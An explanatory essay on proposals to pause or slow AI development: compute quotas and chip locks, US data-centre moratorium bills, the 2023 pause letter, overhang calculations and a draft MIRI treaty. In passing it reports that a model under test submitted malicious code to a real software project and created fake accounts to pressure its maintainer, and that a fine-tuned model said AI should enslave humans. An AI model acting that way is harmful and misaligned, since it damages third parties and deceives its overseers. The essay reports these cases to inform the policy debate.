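*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that would use the same supply chain to stop dangerous training runs in every country. Most of the team are independent researchers, and one works for the campaign group PauseAI.

Chip-producing countries would first agree on how many high-performance AI chips the world may make and divide the total into national quotas. The quotas are modelled on those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets each year for the production of controlled drugs. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above a threshold and would log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record, which inspectors would compare with the factory's output. An international council would then decide which buyers could have chips and how many.

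Production caps are harder to evade than export controls, because smuggling a finished chip takes only a front company and a forged label, while illegal production takes a factory that is very hard to hide. But a cap does nothing about chips that are already in data centres. For those, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest locks in the hardware or its built-in software.

| Lock | How it would work | Development time | Main weakness |
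|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | The chip stops or slows after a set number of operations until an authority renews its licence | Under a year, using software updates | Skilled users could tamper with it or forge licences |
| Fixed sets | Only a limited number of chips can exchange data quickly | Under a year | Developers can train a model across separate groups of chips |
| Tamper-proof caps | A sealed second processor counts operations and halts a run at the limit | Several years | Developers can split a run into smaller ones |
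| Model locking | The chip encrypts a new model, which needs an authority's key to run elsewhere | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model itself |

The locks that could be ready soonest are also the easiest to get around. Google DeepMind has shown that developers can train large models with about a hundredth of the data traffic between chips previously needed, and this undermines fixed sets in particular.

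Developers can get around any limit on single chips by splitting a training run across many of them. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) a month. If an authority licensed each chip for that amount, 10,000 chips could together complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, one of the ceilings that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, without any chip exceeding its allowance. To enforce the ceiling, the authority would have to know which chips are working together, and therefore who owns them and where they are. It would also have to keep lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve. Frontier models have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP since about 2023, so this ceiling would ban much of what developers do now.

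The November 2026 export rule puts a small part of this system into practice. It requires suppliers to find out who uses foreign data centres and sets a threshold in computing power. The threshold is strict, since 760 H100s would need about 13 months to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments can evidently write such rules and apply them across borders, but they have not applied them to their own companies. The pause button would need every major chip-producing country to do so. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that the political will exists yet.

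### Bills to halt new data centres

A few American politicians do want to restrict their own country's compute. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction of AI data centres. The bill would also ban upgrades until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation" and explicitly ends the moratorium, according to the text quoted in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*.

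Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine co-sponsors. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill covers facilities used for large-scale AI development and any that exceed 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 14,000 H100s. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to require government review of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and ensure that data centres do not raise electricity bills or go ahead without local approval.

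Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "existential harm", but much of the bill's support comes from people worried about electricity prices, water and pollution. This gives it broader support than fear of AI alone would. It also means that Congress could meet most of the bill's conditions without making advanced AI any safer, and the delay would end when the laws passed, whether or not alignment researchers had used the time.

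The moratorium would freeze data centre growth but leave existing centres running. Developers could still train larger models by devoting more of their chips to a single run, and better methods would continue to raise capabilities. The moratorium would slow American AI most if it lasted for years, because frontier training has relied on fast growth in compute.

Most members of both parties have rejected a moratorium on AI data centers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (March 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said it would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed.

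Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on a study by the Institute for Progress, gives a forecast that China's compute will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027. If American compute stopped growing and China's kept growing at that rate, China would need about three years to catch up. About 65% of China's compute in 2027 would come from chips designed in the United States, so Washington could lengthen that period by enforcing its export controls. Chinese models might catch up sooner, since they already perform better than their compute would suggest.

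In September 2026, News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported that the House had overwhelmingly passed a much milder bill, requiring state regulators to consider whether data centres should pay the cost of their electricity. Data centres then became a major issue in the midterm elections, and on 17 November leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Congress has not enacted one.

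## The 2023 pause letter and whether a pause would help alignment

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date.

The signatories wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety rules, strict enough to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling their existing models and doing other research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023).

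More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. None of the three companies paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 yet, but he criticised the letter. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

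The six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, before any company had released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4, so even its supporters might have thought it pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that people who think an early pause achieved nothing will be less willing to try another when it matters. The institute has since stopped asking for a fixed period. Its 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures, would also require strong public support before the ban was lifted.

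Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, didn't sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, he argued in Time that six months was far too short to solve alignment and called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some readers took this as a call for violence, while others thought he only wanted governments to enforce an AI treaty as they might enforce one on nuclear weapons.

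### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that a pause longer than six months would make things worse. Belrose, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at EleutherAI, published the essay that September, when the six-month pause would have been ending.

She started from the fact that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they have to watch what an AI does, choose a correction and try again. A pause would restrict alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well. She did not count "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into producing harmful content, as failures of alignment, because people can trick a well-meaning human too.

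Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. She thought this work achieved very little and spread several misleading ideas. The methods that did work, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, came from research on large language models and also made those models more useful. She concluded that alignment research might be unable to flourish while capabilities research was paused.

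She also thought alignment was easier than Yudkowsky did, so she saw less to gain from waiting. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Some commenters replied that researchers can read those numbers without understanding them. Researchers could not yet tell a model that had learned to behave well everywhere from one that behaved well only in situations like its training.

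During a pause on training, companies would still get feedback from customers using their existing models, but they would lose feedback on stronger ones. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that researchers could get much of the benefit of a new model without a public release if its developer shared it with them. Society as a whole probably does need wide deployment to learn to live with a new model.

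### Which research needs stronger models

Alignment research before 2020 is a poor guide to what researchers could achieve during a pause, because they had so little to study then. In a 2023 pause they could have studied GPT-4, and in a pause now they could study far more capable models. In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one user argued that theoretical alignment had received almost no effort in relative terms, so researchers might still make progress without stronger AI. If they needed stronger AI, developers could resume and increase capabilities slowly.

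Two years after the letter, researchers were still finding new things in models of roughly GPT-4's strength. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. Turner and colleagues soon reproduced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A pause at GPT-4's level would hardly have prevented this work.

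Other methods have also needed little computing power. In *Slow down AI*, Matuschak thinks training on human feedback probably benefited from larger models, but notes that much of the progress in interpretability came from very small ones. Inoculation prompting also takes little computing power. Researchers ask a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave later without being asked.

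Some failures appear only in more capable models. GPT-4 could not have carried out the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Researchers limited to GPT-4 would have had no such behaviour to study, which supports Belrose's argument.

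But to explain a failure, researchers may need more time with the model that produced it rather than a stronger model. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), an account of a conversation about pausing, includes a dispute over what the recent attacks mean. One commenter compares the tests to locking a violent drunk in a liquor store, and argues that the models would normally avoid such situations. If the commenter is right, developers may need to change how they train models to pursue a task. They would need a more fundamental fix if the models have harmful goals of their own.

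The UK institute later replayed its test and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Researchers could study this gap between its judgment and its behaviour without training a larger model. A developer that replaces its best model every few months leaves them little time to do so before new failures appear.

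How much researchers could do in a pause also depends on whether they are allowed to use AI. Carlsmith wants AI to do much of the alignment research, so he wants any restraint to leave enough computing power for it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares would rather use the time to make human researchers more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade if it relied on changing the biological brain, and he expects most pauses to be shorter than that.

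### How much a year of delay is worth

Bostrom agrees with Belrose that researchers learn most from the systems that matter. In his model, safety improves at a moderate rate until developers have an AI capable enough to be transformative. Researchers then get a "safety windfall", for much the same reasons that make crunch time valuable. Progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, moderate for several years, and very slow after that.

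Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have come before the windfall. However, Bostrom assumed the rates of progress rather than measuring them. His model also counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die if they wait too long for the medicine that superintelligence might provide.

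Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. He assumes that 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily do this. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate at 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high.

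The dispute is therefore mainly about how fast the danger falls during a pause. Waiting easily passes Carlsmith's test if the risk starts at 20% and two years of research would halve it. It fails, even when the danger is great, if researchers have run out of useful experiments and the risk hardly changes. This is a reason to tie the length of a pause to research results instead of fixing it at six months, as the letter did.

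### Whether development would move elsewhere

Belrose expected a real pause to cover only some Western countries. Companies there might secretly rent chips abroad, and the least cautious researchers would take jobs in other countries. Officials might also delay safety research while they checked whether it could improve capabilities. As rivals caught up, political pressure would grow to lift the pause quickly, whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

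A commenter suggested that a national pause could be a stopgap until governments agreed on stronger international rules. Belrose answered that nobody should assume the stopgap would lead to an agreement. She opposed even a global pause, fearing that a government powerful enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. The 2023 essay *We're not ready* is more hopeful about a national ban, even one with weak enforcement and no limits on hardware or methods, because it would show other countries how seriously the government took the danger. It is less hopeful about executive orders that the next president would probably overturn.

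How long a pause could last depends on how quickly others could make up for having fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. China has between a sixteenth and a seventh of America's AI compute, depending on the measure, so an American pause of about two years could erase its lead.

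Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason for caution about these dates. Its experiments suggest that better methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier general estimate of 22,000. A secret project would use far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the result does not show how much longer the project would take. But estimates based on the largest models probably understate the time it would need.

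In the 2026 conversation about pausing, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, doubted that governments could prevent secret training for more than three or four years. Unlike a weapon meant to deter rivals, which works only if they know about it, AI is useful to its owner even in secret. Antra also feared that politicians would never lift a pause, and that a pause might lead AI systems to treat humans as adversaries.

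Antra agreed that progress was too fast, but would accept some futures in which humans lose power, as long as diverse conscious life survives. People who reject those futures have more reason to take the risks of a pause. The estimate of three or four years does not depend on that value judgment and is consistent with Carlsmith's view that restrictions on compute could work for at least a few years.

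### What happens when a pause ends

Even a pause that nobody evades may build up an overhang, which could make progress jump when the pause ends. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*, explains that gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in fairly simple AIs, while a jump after a pause could suddenly confront them with a much more powerful AI. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps.

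The size of the jump depends on what continues to improve during the pause. An invented example can separate the causes. It uses these assumptions:

- **Chips:** A dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the rate given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).
- **Methods:** The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.3 each year. This is near the low end of the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), since a pause might slow research.
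- **Spending:** Without a pause, the cost of the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI found.
- **Policy:** For two years nobody may train a more capable model, and the rule then ends in one day.

Better chips and methods together cut the cost of training to a third each year. After two years, the same budget therefore buys nine times as much "effective compute", a measure that counts better methods as extra computing power. Without the pause, spending would also have grown, and effective compute would have risen about 10.5-fold a year, or 110-fold in two years.

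| During the two-year pause | Jump when it ends | Delay left after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Training budgets stay the same | 9-fold | 13 months |
| Training budgets double each year | 36-fold | 6 months |
| Training budgets grow 3.5-fold a year | 110-fold | None |
| Budgets stay the same and chips stop improving | 5-fold | 15 months |
| Budgets stay the same, and chips and methods stop improving | None | 24 months |

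A ninefold jump is less than a year's progress at the old pace, so if budgets stay the same, the pause still delays AI by 13 months. Spending affects the delay more than chips do. If developers save their money and spend it all when the pause ends, they can immediately catch up to where they would have been without the pause. This is more plausible now than in 2023 because their existing models earn so much, though investors might not leave the money unused for two years.

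Limiting how fast developers scale up after a pause can prevent the jump even if budgets, chips and methods all keep growing. If a regulator lets effective compute rise only 10.5-fold a year, the pace before the pause, the full 24-month delay lasts as long as the limit does. If the limit is 21-fold a year, developers need almost seven years to catch up after a pause in which budgets kept growing. AI Impacts recommends a gradually rising ceiling or safety tests for this reason. Belrose doubted that governments would design a careful schedule or keep to it.

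Officials could instead limit the number of operations in a training run, which is easier to measure than capability. Developers could still use better methods under the limit, so capabilities would rise during the pause. If budgets didn't change, only the improvement in chips would be left to take effect when the pause ended, and the jump at that point would shrink from ninefold to 1.7-fold. The delay remaining afterwards would still be 13 months, but researchers could study intermediate models during the pause.

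Much larger estimates assume faster growth. In a comment on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, a reader called Logan calculated that training runs could grow 32,000-fold after a three-year pause. Logan assumed that chips and methods would each improve fourfold a year and that spending would double every year. With the rates used here for chips and methods, the same growth in spending gives a 216-fold jump, which is about 150 times smaller but would still be dangerous.

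The essay argues that a pause would also slow the inputs to AI development, because chipmakers would invest less if their largest customers stopped buying chips for bigger training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Other commenters replied that chips have many other buyers and that AI companies would still need them to run existing models. They also thought a pause would have to last for years before it discouraged people from AI careers. The huge demand for AI services in 2026 strengthens their case, at least for a pause that doesn't restrict existing products.

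Developers would also lose practice. AI Impacts points out that a 10²⁸ FLOP training run should go better if the company completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that investors would rather fund tenfold increases, checking the results each time, than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. A ninefold jump fits within one such step, while a 110-fold jump would probably take at least two.

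### Whether such jumps have happened before

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress, the technology's main input kept improving, and progress then returned quickly to its old path. It found no good example.

The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. The record rose little until 1963, when a driver first broke it in a jet-powered car. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Few people put much money into land speed records, so a more valuable technology might have adopted an advance like the jet engine sooner.

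The graph for optical cables is closer to the expected one, with a pause and then a full catch-up, but progress paused because engineers needed to make three design changes at once, not because of a ban. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and production methods presumably improved during that time, but AI Impacts could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. People drank less after the ban than before.

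One explanation is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban often survives to defend it, while the restricted industry has less money to oppose it. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, and those that became indefinite bans. Neither kind produces a large overhang, because unused potential has little time to build up during a short pause and is never released under an indefinite ban. A long pause that ends suddenly would be dangerous, but this is unusual.

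The historical evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because few of the technologies had faced a long ban that a government then lifted in full. A reader of the AI Impacts study also objected that progress in many fields depends on research into the technology itself, which a ban stops, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. The hard drive industry did not catch up after the Thai floods, but the floods stopped production of the drives, while a pause on AI training would leave chip factories running. Some catch-up after such a pause seems likely, but the historical record gives no reason to assume it would be complete.

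### A halt or a steady slowdown

Slowing AI development instead of pausing it would also avoid a sudden ending. In the 2026 LessWrong exchange, one user proposed a slowdown in which the amount of progress made in 2025 would take 5 to 10 years. It could begin immediately and continue until superintelligence, so nobody would have to choose when to start or end a pause. Alignment researchers would still get slightly stronger models to study, and workers would have more time to retrain.

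The user who had defended theoretical research replied that if nobody can tell when it is safe to end a pause, nobody can tell whether it is safe to keep scaling slowly. This user argued that the only additional evidence from scaling is whether everyone is still alive. That goes too far, since the Hugging Face breach served as a warning without killing anyone. But such warnings help only if developers can stop once they receive them.

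A third user proposed halting until scientists broadly agree that they understand the most powerful existing AI, then taking a step forward and halting again. The user was responding to an analogy that compared aligning future AI now to making jetliners safe while people still fly turboprops, and objected that nobody has yet made existing AI, the turboprops in the analogy, safe. Carlsmith also prefers restraint at each new level of capability over a single long pause, but he would not always demand scientific consensus. If secret projects were catching up, a strict standard could do more harm than good.

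A halt is easier to write into law, because a regulator can ban training runs above a given size. But in the example above, even with a fixed limit, better methods would keep capabilities rising at a little over a third of the old pace. To slow progress to between a fifth and a tenth of the old pace, the regulator would have to lower the limit by roughly 30% to 45% every year, or restrict research into methods. A steady slowdown of that size would need tighter controls than those in many proposals for a "pause".

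People who support a slowdown also disagree about whether AI progress should be faster or slower than it is today. The policy analyst Dean Ball signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI. In a comment that the blogger Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball described a temporary slowdown to a pace "much faster than even today's rate". He apparently expects AI research to accelerate so much that even a slowed pace would exceed today's. The LessWrong proposal would make progress 5 to 10 times slower than in 2025.

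Any plan that lets developers resume in steps needs someone to approve each step. Within one country, a company can show a regulator confidential evidence that its next model will be safe. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rivals such as the United States and China. Each would fear that international inspectors might pass its methods to the other, whose secret projects could use them to shorten the pause.

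## A draft treaty that halts large training runs and bans some research

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Under the treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would have to jointly approve many training runs.

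The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to cover the whole world, with the United States and China leading a coalition that presses other countries to join. The drafters admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

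### Limits on training runs and chips

The draft limits the compute in a training run because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only methods from an approved list |
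| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and similar uses |
| Further training of an existing model | Same reports and approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²³ |
| Keeping chips equal to 16 H100s or fewer | No need to declare them |
| Keeping a larger cluster | Transfer to a declared, monitored site within 120 days |

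The training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many are free to download and nobody could recall the copies. The treaty's lower cap on further training would stop anyone from improving them much.

The chip limit supports the training limits because it would be hard to train a forbidden model on 16 unmonitored H100s. Together, these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running without a break, they would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners of larger clusters would keep their chips but might have to use them remotely. The drafters think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters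 of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find, so the limit of 16 would be hard to enforce. Governments would also track new AI chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. In an emergency, a technical body under the council could change the limits at once, but only for 30 days unless the council agreed. Countries that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, another country could sabotage or bomb their data centres if it explained publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues concede that this may not work,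 since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

The vetoes also weaken enforcement. Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, and each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to watch the other.

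The drafters suggest reaching the treaty in stages. The two governments might begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before the treaty took effect.

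The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong safeguards against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Expert agreement would be hard to reach during the halt, because researchers would have no stronger models to test their methods on. Carlsmith's approach of restraint at each new level of capability would give them such models, but with more danger along the way. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other wanted to end it.

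### Why a compute limit wears out

Scher and colleagues argue that limiting compute alone would fail because better methods would make up for the limit. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. After *t* years, a legal run could therefore achieve what once took 3ᵗ times as much compute, a factor that reaches 10 after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce what had taken 10²⁵ FLOP, and after 4.2 years what had taken 10²⁶.

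Small clusters become more dangerous at the same rate. With today's methods, sixteen H100s need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After 2.1 years of progress they could achieve the same result in 73 days, and after 4.2 years in a week. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

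Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would no longer matter.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies partly on that estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5-fold.

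Other recent estimates are much higher. Ho guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the gain is around tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the minimum compute needed to match an existing level of capability has fallen.

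| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until a fixed limit allows what once took ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 2.7-fold | 2 years 4 months |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 years 1 month |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1 year 10 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely reveal how much compute they used, and a high test score may not mean that a model is generally more capable. Some of the gain may also come from distillation, which means training smaller models to imitate larger ones. The treaty would allow models already above the ceiling to stay in use, so developers could distill them. Legally trained models might therefore catch up with them quickly but surpass them more slowly.

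The calculation also assumes that methods would improve as fast under a limit as they do now, but some of the measured improvement may come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that a modern transformer beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which bring larger benefits at larger scale, could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

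If that is right, a limit on training runs would slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. For example, if two thirds of the progress, on a logarithmic scale, depends on larger runs, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 1.4-fold, and algorithmic progress would take 6.3 years to weaken the limit by a factor of ten. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models is an extrapolation. They also did not test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks explain much of the progress.

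Peter Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, listed 36 innovations in two leading models and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). Half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s, which is half the number the treaty would let people keep unmonitored.

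This count gives every innovation the same weight, but *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that the most valuable ones tend to depend on a lot of compute. In its tests on a small model, those methods either made no difference or slightly hurt performance. Researchers confined to small clusters might discard such methods or waste years on ideas that fail at scale, though they could still find some useful innovations.

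How much a research ban adds therefore depends on the length of the halt. In a later paper, *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That may be too pessimistic if large runs matter as much as the experiments suggest, because officials could occasionally lower the limit during a halt of two or three years. The case for a ban is much stronger over decades, since even a 1.4-fold yearly gain would make methods about 1,500 times as efficient after 20 years.

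### What the ban would cover

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train models outside monitored sites, or to get around the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. A research division with a representative from every member country would decide which restricted work could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. It could revise these restrictions as the field changed, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

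Under the draft treaty, nobody could fund, teach, host or publish prohibited work. Scientists who accidentally found a forbidden method would report it through a secure channel. Each country would set its own penalties, which Scher (2026) thinks could include prison (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). A footnote to the draft suggests that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

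Many researchers would need new jobs. The drafters cite as a model the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. The number of AI researchers involved is manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in their companies.

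Scher lists 28 ways to find or prevent violations. The most promising for secret projects are ordinary intelligence work and whistleblowers, who could receive asylum for their families as well as money. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher prefers automatic checks for companies that inspectors already know about. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. This would partly address the fear that inspectors might pass one country's methods to the other, though both sides would have to trust the system.

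Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in any training run on a monitored cluster. A team that found a better method on a few hidden chips would want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors could recognise it. The check would not help if the team also had a large hidden cluster.

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would lower the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 12%. Developers would then need 21 years to get ten times as much out of the compute they were allowed. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since many researchers now duplicate one another's work and the people who carried on might be unusually able.

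### Earlier restraints on research

The drafters' main precedent for secrecy is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Szilard's wartime arrangement with journals had been voluntary, but the Act punished disclosure with fines and prison. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out. The American monopoly still ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb with help from spies who had worked inside the American project. Countries that knew the principles still had to obtain uranium or plutonium, which was slow and hard to hide, whereas an AI researcher who learns a better training method can try it on chips that many companies already own.

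Nobody has settled whether such a law is compatible with free speech in the United States. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled. A ban on publishing AI methods would probably raise the same question, and it would affect far more people.

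Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists sometimes accept prohibitions when they are unsure they can contain a danger. The guidelines ruled out experiments such as copying genes for toxins, but the biologists expected to continue most of their work under safety rules. The American authorities relaxed those rules within a few years as experiments proved less dangerous than many had feared. The AI treaty would go much further, stopping the main work of a rich industry, possibly for decades. Researchers also could not safely run the forbidden experiment to find out whether the fear was justified.

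Human cloning is the most encouraging case. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries then banned the cloning of people, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. There is still no credible report of a cloned baby. But the bans mostly cover a single, easily recognised act and leave most related research alone. Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, which suggests that cloning a person has become easier. Similar progress in AI would undermine the treaty, because each advance in general methods makes the forbidden system cheaper to build. There is also much less money in cloning people than in AI.

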